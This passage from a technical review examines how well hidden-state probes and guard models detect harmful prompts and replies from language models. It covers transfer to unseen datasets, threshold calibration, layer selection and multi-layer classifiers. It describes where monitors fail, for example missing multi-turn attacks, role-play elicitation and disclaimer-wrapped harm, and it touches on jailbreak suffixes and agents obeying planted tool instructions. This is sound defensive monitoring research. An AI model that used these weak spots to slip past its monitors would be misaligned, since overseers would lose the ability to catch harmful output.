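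The main test uses two datasets that are not among these sources. DiaSafety contains 1,094 conversational examples whose safety often depends on context, and Harmful Advice contains 550 examples of advice. The table gives AUROC with 95% confidence intervals.

| Monitor or guard | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| *AERIC* on Qwen3-8B | 0.714 (0.684–0.743) | 0.858 (0.822–0.893) |
| *AERIC* on Gemma-4-E4B | 0.718 (0.688–0.747) | 0.829 (0.786–0.869) |
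| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.683 (0.651–0.713) | 0.822 (0.783–0.858) |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.686 (0.659–0.712) | 0.678 (0.657–0.701) |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.490 (0.456–0.524) | 0.371 (0.317–0.426) |

The monitor transferred from explicit harm in its training data to implicit harm in new datasets, and it worked about equally well with the states of two different models. Its lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard that reads text as it appears, is less certain because the intervals overlap. These results compare the monitor with guards rather than with its own score on FineHarm, so they don't measure how much performance it lost on the new datasets.

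An AUROC of 0.71 is also low for practical use. Under the normal-distribution formula given earlier, it corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.8, and the monitor would catch only about 6% of harmful replies at a 1% false-alarm rate.

This test uses the smoothed score at the end of each reply, and with these smoothing weights the last seven tokens supply about 92% of that score. It therefore doesn't measure early warning, although the wording of the heads' tasks suggests that purpose. The hazard head alone reached 0.687 on Harmful Advice, and adding the support head raised this to 0.843. One reason may be that the hazard label, read literally, returns to 0 once harm has begun, whereas the support head was also trained on text from after that point. The advice-oriented text in the support head's training data may also have helped. The residual head added another 1.5 points on each dataset.

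DiaSafety dates from 2022, before either model existed, so neither model can have written the dataset's labelled responses. The hidden states therefore come from forced decoding on another author's text, which adds the weakness described earlier.

*AERIC* also tests monitoring during live generation, using harmful requests from HarmBench and SocialHarmBench. For this test, it sets the threshold on held-out source data so that at most 10% of the safe examples there are flagged. The table shows the share of requests that had triggered an alarm by the 8th and 64th tokens of the answer.

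| Requests and model | Hidden-state monitor: 8 tokens | 64 tokens | Qwen3Guard-Stream: 8 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 64.4% | 4.7% | 10.6% |
| HarmBench, Gemma-4-E4B | 34.4% | 46.6% | 4.4% | 32.8% |
| SocialHarmBench, Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| SocialHarmBench, Gemma-4-E4B | 67.6% | 73.6% | 6.0% | 29.6% |

These are alarm rates, not recall, because they count alarms on harmless answers too. Between 74% and 93% of the hidden-state monitor's alarms came within the first eight tokens of an answer, so the monitor may be reacting mostly to the harmful request, which remains in the context, and stopping some answers that would have been refusals. Qwen3-8B often refuses harmful requests. In *ForeSight*, which uses other prompts, three judge models agreed that 458 of Qwen3-8B's 550 replies to HarmEval's harmful requests were harmless and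 that only nine were harmful. Counting the alarms on refusals would show whether the monitor is stopping them.

### Predicting the reply from its first token

The detector in *ForeSight* reads the hidden states just after the first generated token and predicts whether the finished reply will be harmful. This is harder than recognising a harmful request, because all five datasets supply risky prompts and the label depends on the model's answer. Three language models judge each complete reply, and only replies on which all three agree are kept. This removes 21% to 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies from each dataset, presumably the hardest to classify.

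The detector first trains a linear classifier at each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. It keeps the dimensions with the largest weights, groups those that rise and fall together across the training examples, and averages each group. A small MLP takes the averages from all the selected layers as input, with more weight on layers whose classifiers did well. For Llama on HarmEval, this reduces 92,160 numbers to 648.

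To test transfer, the paper trains the detector on one dataset and tests it on the other four. The next table gives the average F1 on those four.

| Training dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 0.593 | 0.617 |
| S-Eval | 0.586 | 0.722 |
| CatQA | 0.494 | 0.587 |
| ToxicChat | 0.527 | 0.645 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.419 | 0.596 |
| Average | 0.523 | 0.633 |
| Average when trained and tested on the same dataset | 0.731 | 0.767 |

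The detector's F1 fell by about 21 points on Llama and 13 on Qwen. The published accuracies show that this is macro-F1, which averages both classes. The right baseline is therefore the score from giving every reply its dataset's more common label, which would be about 0.40 on Llama and 0.48 on Qwen. By that measure, almost nothing the Llama detector learned from WildJailbreak carried over to other data.

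Losses also varied with the test data. When the Llama detector trained on HarmEval, its F1 on CatQA was 0.601, compared with 0.637 after training on CatQA itself. On ToxicChat the corresponding figures were 0.583 and 0.793. (The column labels for these transfer results appear to be swapped in the paper, and the figures here follow the corrected reading.)

The Qwen results rest on very few harmful replies. HarmEval and CatQA have nine each, which leaves even fewer for training. The detector's best score on familiar data, 0.831 on HarmEval, is consistent with a test set containing one harmful reply, which the detector caught while raising one false alarm.

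*ForeSight* appears to overstate its detector's lead over Latent Guard, the monitor that Zhao and colleagues built. On Qwen's familiar data, the scores it reports for Latent Guard match F1 for the harmful class alone, which is a stricter measure than macro-F1. After conversion to macro-F1, Latent Guard averages about 0.72 against the detector's 0.77, and it scores slightly higher than the detector on WildJailbreak. The drop in the detector's own scores between datasets is therefore more trustworthy than its lead over Latent Guard.

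The paper also applies the HarmEval classifier, without retraining, to states at other positions. It remained useful at later tokens, more consistently on Llama than on Qwen, but did worse on the prompt's last state, just before the first generated token. The paper interprets this as a sign that the first token adds information. A simpler possible explanation is that the same information lies along a different direction in the prompt's last state. Training a separate classifier on that state would distinguish between the two explanations.

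Some of the detector's errors resemble those of prompt monitors. It wrongly flagged safe or evasive replies to sensitive prompts, and it missed harmful replies that included disclaimers or were elicited through role-play. The false positives are consistent with risk in the prompt carrying over into the first reply state.

*ForeSight* also reports an F1 of 0.883 on Mistral-7B, but the detector was trained on Mistral's own hidden states, so the result doesn't test transfer between models.

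### Longer inputs and longer conversations

Harm may occupy a small part of a long reply, just as it may in a long prompt. The best evidence on this problem comes from Kramár and colleagues, whose probes read only inputs to Gemini. Some inputs are multi-turn conversations, which can include earlier replies, but the probes never score a reply in progress. The training data includes multi-turn conversations but nothing as long as the long test prompts, some of which approach a million tokens.

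Averaging over tokens failed on these long prompts, as described earlier. An attention probe, which learns how much weight each token deserves, had nearly the same trouble, because its weights still spread over the whole input. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected restricts the weighted average to a window of ten tokens and takes the highest window:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

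Here $v_j$ is token $j$'s score and $a_j$ is its learned weight. The full probe has ten such attention heads. A short attack can now produce a high score no matter how much harmless code surrounds it.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Benign long prompts flagged | Benign multi-turn security chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
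| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention, ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The windows solved most of the length problem without long training data, which made training take 22 times as much compute. Multi-turn attacks remained hard to detect. The selected probe missed about three times as many of them as of short attacks, even though it had trained on multi-turn conversations. Their harmful purpose emerges gradually, so there may be no ten-token passage that reveals it. The moving average caught nearly all of them but also flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations.

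An output monitor faces the same trade-off between averages and maxima on long text. The error rates can't be carried over to output monitors, because users' requests are a different kind of text from models' answers and these prompts all concern cyberattacks.

### How many studies held out a whole harm dataset?

Monitors that read generated tokens carried over to new harm data in all three studies that tested them, if "new" means that the probe was trained on no examples from the test dataset. Shu and colleagues held out two datasets, *AERIC* held out four, and *ForeSight* held out four at a time. But Shu and colleagues tuned their trigger settings on the test data to get their benchmark scores, so only *AERIC* and *ForeSight* report results on datasets that were new to both the probe and the threshold. The *ForeSight* detector reads only the first generated token, and its results on new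 datasets come from a separate transfer test, because the main results use datasets also used in training. The *AERIC* monitor follows the whole reply, but its AUROCs come from finished text, and its live tests count alarms without checking the answers. Kramár and colleagues also held out whole attack collections, including long prompts and jailbreaks, but their probes read prompt states and were tested on a single kind of harm.

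## Does an alarm threshold set on one dataset hold on another?

An alarm threshold set on one dataset often does not hold on another. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless text from one source can flag a quarter of it from another, even when the probe still ranks harmful text above harmless text fairly well. Resetting the threshold on the new data corrects the false-alarm rate but usually lowers recall. Most of the evidence concerns prompt states, with Li and Xue's test on written replies the main exception.

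### Same ranking, different alarms

Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and harmful scores with mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 2.33, the monitor flags 1% of benign replies and 75% of harmful ones. The table shows what happens if a change of style moves every score up or down by 1.69 while the threshold stays at 2.33.

| | Original data | Scores up by 1.69 | Scores down by 1.69 |
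|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 26% | 0.003% |
| Recall | 75% | 99% | 15% |
| Precision if 1 reply in 1,000 is harmful | 7% | 0.4% | 84% |

In a set of 100,000 replies, 100 of them harmful, the original monitor catches 75 of the harmful replies and raises about 1,000 false alarms. After the upward shift, it catches 99 and raises about 26,000 false alarms. After the downward shift, it misses 85 harmful replies, but the problem is harder to notice because the few alarms it still raises are mostly correct.

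Even if the mean of the benign scores stays at 0, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 6% when their standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5.

### Longer replies have more chances to trigger an alarm

Suppose a monitor uses the maximum rule, and each of the $n$ tokens in a harmless reply crosses the threshold independently with probability $p$. The chance of a false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each token independently has a probability $p = 0.0001$ of triggering a false alarm, a 500-token reply has a 5% chance of at least one false alarm and a 2,000-token reply has an 18% chance. A threshold set on short replies can therefore produce too many false alarms on long ones, even if the token scores have the same distribution.

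Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their scores are not independent and high scores tend to come in runs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold for any kind of dependence. The false-alarm rate for a reply lies between $p$ and $np$ (or 1, if $np$ is larger). For the 2,000-token reply, the range is 0.01% to 20%, and the rate under independence is near the top. Only a test on replies of realistic length can show where a given monitor falls in this range.

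The share of tokens that trigger an alarm also depends on the text. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) tests a probe for memorised text, using a threshold that 10% of tokens exceed on the Pile, a large collection of general text. The share was 3.8% on number-heavy answers and 12.7% on UltraChat instructions. These figures count all high scores on finished text, whether or not they were mistakes.

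### How far the false-alarm rate moves

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained a linear probe on prompt states from a middle layer of Vicuna-7B. They set its threshold to block 1% of 805 general instructions. On JailbreakBench, the probe separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked 26 of the 100 benign ones. It also blocked 15% of 400 safe OR-Bench requests. (A probe at an earlier layer raised fewer false alarms but was much worse at detecting harm.)

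Both of those benign sets resemble harmful requests by design. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) also found a large shift on prompts from real users. They trained a linear probe for each of four chat models and set its threshold to flag 5% of 200 benign prompts from Dolly. They then measured false alarms on ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real user prompts. The table also shows the average detection rate across twelve families of jailbreak attacks, with the Dolly threshold and with a threshold reset on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts.

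| Model | False alarms on ToxicChat | False alarms on WildChat | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%. They also tested whether the small calibration set caused the false alarms, using MTK, a different hidden-state detector. MTK raised fewer false alarms when calibrated on equally small samples of ToxicChat than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number.

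Dolly was a particularly poor choice for setting these probes' threshold because their benign training examples included other Dolly prompts. The probes had learned to give Dolly-like text low scores, which pulled the threshold down. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly.

An alarm threshold can fail to hold even across tasks within one benchmark. Gao used hidden states from the last token of an AI agent's input, just before its next action, to predict whether the agent would carry out instructions planted in a tool's output. Gao set the threshold on some of AgentDojo's user tasks and tested it on others, counting a false alarm when any safe attempt in a set of ten triggered the monitor. The false-alarm rate was meant to stay within 10%, but it was 18.7% on the test tasks. If both groups of tasks had come from the same distribution, the chance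 of a rate that high would have been about 0.2%.

The same procedure kept false alarms under the same 10% limit on two other benchmarks, at 2.0% for a monitor of high-stakes prompts and 8.7% for one that predicts refusals. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a separate direction to detect compliance in each of 20 domains and tested each direction on the other 19. AUROC was at least 0.79 for all 380 pairs. A threshold set for 5% false alarms in one domain gave a median of 7% in the others, but 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile. An operator who finds a modest change on one new dataset could still face a much larger one on the next.

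### What retuning can and can't repair

Li and Xue's probe failed in the other direction when they ran it on 1,000 English replies from BeaverTails, half of them labelled unsafe by people. At the default threshold of zero, it missed most of the unsafe replies. They then chose a new threshold to maximise F1.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, default threshold | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
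| Probe, retuned threshold | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.795 |
| Two guard models | – | – | About 0.85 |

Retuning the threshold closed most of the gap to the guards, which shows that the probe's ranking still largely held when it moved from Chinese training data to English replies. But retuning also raised the false-alarm rate, which F1 does not show. With 500 safe replies in the test, the published precision and recall imply that the rate rose from about 3% to about 20%. If only one reply in 1,000 were harmful, retuning would lower precision from about 1.3% to 0.4%, so a threshold that maximises F1 on a half-harmful dataset is a poor choice for ordinary traffic.

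In Tehabsim and colleagues' study, retuning the threshold to lower the false-alarm rate also reduced detection by 20 to 36 percentage points, because much of the detection at the Dolly threshold had depended on flagging too many prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe would probably also detect less at a lower false-alarm rate. If its scores for harmful and harmless prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.93 would give a recall of only about 40% at a 1% false-alarm rate on JailbreakBench, compared with the 89% of harmful prompts it blocked at its original threshold.

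A small change in the threshold can also affect some attacks far more than others. MTK compares a prompt's hidden states with stored harmful and harmless examples at each layer. On Llama-2, it separated benign prompts from one family of attacks, which add an adversarial suffix to a harmful request, with an AUROC of 0.94. Tehabsim and colleagues found that it detected 11% of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because nearly all the attacks' scores lay in a narrow band just below the first threshold. A detection rate averaged over many attacks would hide this jump.

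New thresholds helped little on Schwarz's same-topic pairs because the scores ranked harmful and harmless requests less accurately there, and changing the threshold can't fix the ranking. Any threshold that let more harmless requests through also missed more harmful ones.

### How much labelled data retuning needs

None of these studies measures how a monitor improves as labelled examples from the new dataset are added. Gao does give a minimum number of benign examples for controlling false alarms. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among $m$ independent benign examples. This threshold is too low only if all $m$ scores fall below the point that a share $\alpha$ of benign scores exceed, which has a probability of $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that probability below $\delta$, we need

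$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

The table applies the formula with $\delta = 0.05$, which means 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is no higher than intended.

| Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Benign examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimums, and a threshold at the top of the benign scores may catch few harmful outputs. More examples allow a lower threshold with the same guarantee. The examples must also be independent and come from the same distribution as the traffic being monitored. Hundreds of tokens from one reply, or ten attempts at one task, don't count as separate examples. On a benchmark of web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent benign cases for calibration, so the procedure set no threshold for either 5% or 10%.

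When harm is rare, controlling false alarms may require almost no labelling. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a threshold that flags 1% of unlabelled traffic has a false-alarm rate between about 0.9% and 1%. Measuring recall needs far more labels. Estimating a recall of 75% to within five percentage points takes about 290 harmful examples, and finding them by random sampling would mean labelling around 290,000 replies. Operators can use harmful examples from a benchmark instead, but this measures recall only on that benchmark.

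### Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate

A badly placed threshold can make a monitor look better than it is, because any monitor catches more harm when it flags more of everything. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, the test set includes 2,248 reworded requests that look as if they belong to the wrong class. The harmless ones appear inside jailbreak text or contain violent-sounding words.

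With thresholds set to flag about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, a linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasively framed and 79% of the jailbreak-style harmful requests that the models had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded requests, of which the models refused only 4.5%.

For a fairer comparison, Mishra and colleagues treated each model's refusals as a detector, counting refusals of harmful requests as catches and refusals of harmless ones as false alarms. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless reworded requests as the model refused. The models refused 32.1% of the harmful requests.

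The table shows how many the monitors caught when reading the last token of the user's instruction or the last token of the whole prompt. All figures are medians over 15 models.

| Monitor | Last token of instruction | Last token of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 22.5% | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, 100 training examples per class | 26.1% | 40.3% |
| Linear probe, 2,000 per class | 31.5% | 30.1% |
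| MLP probe, 2,000 per class | 36.0% | 29.3% |

No monitor applied at the end of the instruction reliably beat the models' own refusals. The MLP had a higher median than refusal, but it did clearly better in only two models and clearly worse in two others. A similar classifier on sentence embeddings caught 34.9%, and Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model, caught 39.5%.

Latent Guard did beat refusal at the end of the prompt, but there, as noted earlier, the gain tracked each model's own refusals. To measure this, Mishra and colleagues took the requests on which exactly one of two models, A and B, refused. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which the monitor on A predicts A's refusals on those requests, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B. Their statistic is

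$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

A monitor that judged only the request and gave it the same score on both models could not predict both models' opposite decisions, so its $\Pi$ would be zero. Latent Guard's $\Pi$ was 0.05 at the end of the instruction and 0.42 at the end of the prompt. The probability that a model's first reply token begins a refusal, which is about as direct a measure of the decision as possible, had a $\Pi$ of 0.49.

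The same pattern held across all 38 combinations of monitor, training set and token position. The median gain over refusal was at most 3 points for combinations with a $\Pi$ of 0.18 or less, and 4 to 10 points for those with a $\Pi$ of 0.25 or more. No combination had a $\Pi$ between those values. Training on more harm labels also made the probes perform worse at the end-of-prompt position, as expected if their advantage came from predicting refusal.

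Part of the advantage may not be real. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. Of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method counted as answers, 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals that the search had missed. Each threshold also depended on only about 24 flagged harmless requests per model, so the results for individual models are imprecise.

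The choice of harmless requests used to set the threshold could even reverse the result. When the threshold was set only on harmless requests containing violent-sounding words, the linear probe reading the end of the instruction, trained on 2,000 examples per class, caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful requests than refusal did. At that threshold, it also flagged 59% of the harmless requests inside jailbreak text, while the models refused 4% of them.

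## How should the layer be chosen, and does reading several layers avoid the choice?

Developers should choose the layer using datasets the probe was not trained on, because the better layers often score almost the same on familiar data. Reading several layers removes the need to pick one. In the two studies that compared this with reading a single layer on unseen datasets, reading several raised average scores by three to five points, which recovered only part of what the probes had lost on new data.

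### Familiar data can't rank the good layers

Wang and colleagues repeated one of their transfer tests at the first, middle and last layers of three models. At each layer, they trained a probe on the last prompt token, using prompts from BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca. They measured accuracy on unseen prompts from the same two datasets and recall on AdvBench.

| Model | Layer | Familiar data | AdvBench |
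|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | First | 94.2% | 24.0% |
| | Middle | 99.7% | 38.4% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First | 97.9% | 23.3% |
| | Middle | 99.6% | 31.7% |
| | Last | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | First | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| | Middle | 99.9% | 46.0% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 43.4% |

On familiar data, the middle layer scored highest in all three models. On AdvBench it was also best in Gemma and Qwen, but in Llama the last layer's detection rate was 10 points higher. Choosing Llama's layer by its score on familiar data would therefore have meant using the worse layer for AdvBench because of a 0.1-point lead. The familiar test set has at most 200 prompts, so even the largest gap between a middle and a last layer, 0.3 points, amounts to less than one prompt.

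Scores on familiar data are enough to rule out a poor layer, but not to choose between two good ones. The first layer, for example, was the weakest on both tests in every model.

The AdvBench figures don't give a reliable ranking of the layers either. With about 500 prompts, a recall near 40% has a margin of error of about four points, so only Llama's gap is clearly larger than sampling error. The figures are also recalls at a fixed threshold, without each layer's false-alarm rate, so they don't show which layer ranks prompts best.

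Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the layer doesn't solve the transfer problem. Their figures support this, since even a monitor reading the best layer missed more than half of AdvBench.

### A layer can separate sources better than harm

The two probes that Alotaibi and Ahmed trained on Vicuna-7B show another way a layer can be unsuitable. One reads prompt states at layer 16, halfway through the model, and the other at layer 8. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested both probes on harmful and benign prompts from JailbreakBench, and also tested how well each probe's score separates two harmless collections. A probe that responded only to harm would get 0.5 on the second test.

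| | Layer 8 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful against benign prompts, AUROC | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| Two harmless collections, AUROC | 0.866 | 0.792 |
| Harmful against benign prompts, $d'$ | 0.52 | 2.12 |
| Two harmless collections, $d'$ | 1.57 | 1.15 |

The last two rows convert AUROC to $d'$ with the normal-distribution formula. At layer 8, the difference between two harmless sources is three times as large as the difference between harmful and benign prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed call this probe substantially a topic detector, although the two harmless sources may also differ in length or style.

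Layer 16 is much better, but a change of source can still shift its scores substantially even when nothing harmful is present. Its $d'$ between harmless collections is 1.15, more than half its $d'$ for harm.

The layer-8 probe raised fewer false alarms on new data than the layer-16 probe. It blocked 7% of JailbreakBench's benign prompts and 1% of the safe OR-Bench requests, compared with 26% and 15%. AUROC can show that two collections' scores differ, but it doesn't measure false alarms, because it compares all the scores and false alarms depend only on the highest ones. A collection's scores can be lower than the other's, or higher on average and still rarely cross the threshold. The two kinds of error therefore need separate checks.

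### A test for choosing the layer

These results suggest a selection procedure, though none of the studies here has tried it as a whole.

1. Train a probe at each candidate layer and score it on entire datasets that it didn't train on. Each should contain both harmful and benign texts, so that the score measures ranking and doesn't depend on an inherited threshold.
2. Score at least two unseen harmless collections, and reject any layer that separates them better than it separates harmful from benign texts.
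3. Set the threshold on one harmless collection and measure the false-alarm rate on the others.
4. Test the chosen layer on another dataset that played no part in the first three steps.

For the second step, the comparison at layer $\ell$ can use

$$M_\ell = d'_{\text{harm}} - d'_{\text{source}}$$

If the AUROC between the harmless collections is below 0.5, one first subtracts it from 1, since separation in either direction shows that the probe responds to the source. With the figures above, $M$ is −1.05 at layer 8 and 0.97 at layer 16, so the test rejects layer 8. Passing the test doesn't prove that layer 16 is good enough, and the third step would reveal its 26% false-alarm rate.

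The fourth step matters because developers use data to choose the layer, so scores on those same datasets can be too high, as may have happened in Fomin's study. Repeating the whole procedure with each dataset in turn as the final test avoids this. With seven datasets and 36 layers, the layer search requires training 756 small probes, one for each combination of a layer and a pair of excluded datasets. The language model still needs to process each text only once.

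For an output monitor, all of these collections should consist of replies written by the monitored model.

### Do different datasets point to the same layers?

*UpSafe°C* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) chooses layers for a different purpose. It makes a model safer by copying the MLPs in a few layers, training the copies on harmful requests, and adding a router that selects which version processes each token. To choose the layers, it trains a linear probe at every layer on the last prompt token, using 1,000 harmful and 915 benign prompts from the STAR-1 dataset. It then keeps the three layers with the lowest binary cross-entropy on a 20% validation split.

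Loss can distinguish probes whose accuracy is equally close to 100%, because it also reflects their confidence. A correct answer given a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the total loss, while one given 0.7 adds 0.36. But Sun and colleagues use the same learning rate and 50 training passes at every layer, so unless the states are rescaled first, layers with larger values may reach a lower loss only because they fit faster.

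Sun and colleagues repeated the scan on WildJailbreak and XSTest and described the selected layers as "highly consistent across datasets", with only minor changes in loss. They show this in a plot for Qwen2.5-14B but give no measure of agreement. In all three instruction-tuned models they scanned, the signal was concentrated in a few intermediate layers.

This is useful evidence that a layer scan's result doesn't depend entirely on one dataset, but each scan trains new probes on the same dataset it tests them on. Layer 25 could be the best layer for both a STAR-1 probe and an XSTest probe even if the two probes use different directions, in which case the STAR-1 probe would still fail on XSTest. Finding the layer where a probe transfers best would require training on one dataset and validating on another.

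Sun and colleagues also found that adding the copies to the top-ranked layers worked better than adding them to random ones, with the best results at around three layers. This supports using the scan to decide where to modify a model, which is a different task from monitoring it. The scan gave less consistent results in distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's output. For those models, the researchers used the layers they had found in the corresponding instruction-tuned models.

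*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) linked generalisation to probe depth, but according to a November 2026 note on the paper, errors in its evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported.

### Why several layers might do better than one

Suppose $L$ layers each give a score with the same $d'$, and the random variation within each class has a correlation of $\rho$ between any two layers. Averaging the scores leaves the gap between the class means unchanged but reduces the variation around them, so that

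$$d'_{\text{average}} = d'\sqrt{\frac{L}{1+(L-1)\rho}}$$

If four layers each have a $d'$ of 2 and their scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging the scores gives a $d'$ of 2.53 and raises AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96. With a correlation of 0.9, $d'$ rises only to 2.08. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so the correlation between their scores is probably closer to 0.9. Averaging layers that are far apart should help more, provided each separates the classes reasonably well.

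Averaging does not remove an error that all the layers share. If a new writing style raises every layer's score by one standard deviation, the average rises by the same amount, but its random variation is smaller. In the first example, the shift equals 1.26 of the average's smaller standard deviations. A threshold set for 1% false alarms would then flag 14% of harmless texts in the new style, compared with 9% for a single layer. Reading more layers can therefore improve the ranking while making an old threshold less reliable. If the new style raises the scores at some layers and lowers them at others, the shifts partly cancel and averaging helps.

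### SIREN: selected dimensions from every layer

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed multi-layer method. Its classifier, SIREN, reads finished prompts and responses. It first averages each layer's states over all the tokens in the text, giving one vector $x_\ell$ per layer.

Like the detector in *ForeSight*, SIREN trains a sparse linear probe at each layer and keeps the dimensions with the largest weights. SIREN keeps enough dimensions to account for a chosen share of the total weight, usually 60% to 90%. Jiao and colleagues call these dimensions "safety neurons". In Llama-3.2-1B, reaching 60% takes 571 of the 32,706 dimensions, and reaching 90% takes 4,214.

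Next, each layer gets a weight based on its probe's F1 on validation data, $f_\ell$:

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{f_\ell - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

SIREN gives the best layer a weight of 1 and the worst a weight of 0. If three layers had F1 scores of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.79, their weights would be 0, 0.67 and 1. SIREN multiplies each layer's selected dimensions by that layer's weight, joins the results into one vector and passes it to an MLP, which makes the final decision.

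SIREN replaces the choice of one layer with a choice of weights, but it bases those weights on familiar data. With Wang and colleagues' accuracies on familiar data, its formula would give the first layer a weight of 0 in every model, the middle layer 1, and the last layer between 0.89 and 0.98. SIREN would thus drop the weakest layer and give the two good ones nearly equal weight. That is a sensible hedge when nobody knows which of them will transfer better, although the weights contain almost no information about transfer.

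Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the training portions of seven safety datasets and tested it on the same seven. On Qwen3-4B, its macro-F1 averaged 86.7%, while the best single-layer linear probe reached about 79%. SIREN reads more layers and also uses an MLP, so the gain of almost eight points combines the effects of both changes. Li and Xue gained five points in F1 at a single layer by replacing a linear probe with an MLP. Comparing SIREN with an MLP trained on its best single layer would show how much the other layers contribute.

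The weighting itself added 1.3 points over giving every layer the same weight, on both Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. Nearly half of that gain came from OpenAI's moderation set, the smallest of the seven. On ToxicChat the gain was 0.3 points or less.

SIREN also beat guard models built on the same four base models, by 3.3 to 15 points on average. Jiao and colleagues note that SIREN's precision and recall stay balanced across the benchmarks, whereas Qwen3Guard-0.6B's recall is 95% on one dataset and 63% on another. They suggest that language models already contain a consistent concept of harm. But SIREN was trained on examples from all of these benchmarks, so it may have learned to recognise each benchmark and apply its labelling rule, as Fomin's source classifier could have done.

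### SIREN on reasoning traces and unfinished text

Only one of SIREN's tests uses an unseen benchmark, Think. It consists of reasoning traces that three models produced in response to harmful prompts, with human annotations of where the traces become unsafe. SIREN had a higher F1 than the guards on traces from all three models, by an average of 11.2 points for the largest pair. The comparison doesn't include a single-layer probe, so it can't show that reading several layers caused the better transfer.

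Jiao and colleagues also ran SIREN on unfinished traces. At each token, they averaged the states up to that point and applied the trained classifier unchanged, with a threshold of 0.5. They measured recall at the end of the unsafe passage and at positions up to 256 tokens later. SIREN caught more unsafe traces than Qwen3Guard-Stream at every position.

These results are for already generated text, not live generation, and the model whose hidden states SIREN reads often didn't write the trace. They also cover only unsafe traces, so they don't include a false-alarm rate on safe ones.

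A running average also responds slowly when harm starts late. After 1,000 harmless tokens, a harmful passage of 50 tokens makes up less than 5% of the average. The same kind of dilution made averaging probes miss long prompt attacks. SIREN did better at this task on Qwen3-0.6B than on Qwen3-4B, and Jiao and colleagues offer no definite explanation for the difference.

### How much the extra layers help on unseen data

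Jiao and Anderson, who also co-wrote SIREN, compared single-layer and multi-layer probes on familiar and unseen benchmarks, using hidden states from finished agent trajectories. The multi-layer probe selects the most informative dimensions at each layer of Qwen3-4B and combines them. The single-layer probe uses the layer that did best on validation data from the training benchmarks. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

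| Benchmark | Familiar: one layer | Familiar: several | Held out: one layer | Held out: several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.0% | 97.0% | 85.4% | 89.4% |
| TraceSafe | 77.5% | 86.5% | 41.7% | 48.3% |
| ATBench | 93.5% | 94.5% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| ASSEBench | 85.2% | 89.8% | 73.5% | 84.3% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 67.9% | 72.7% | 56.2% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 65.1% | 76.9% | 58.8% | 56.2% |
| Average | 80.7% | 86.2% | 62.6% | 65.7% |

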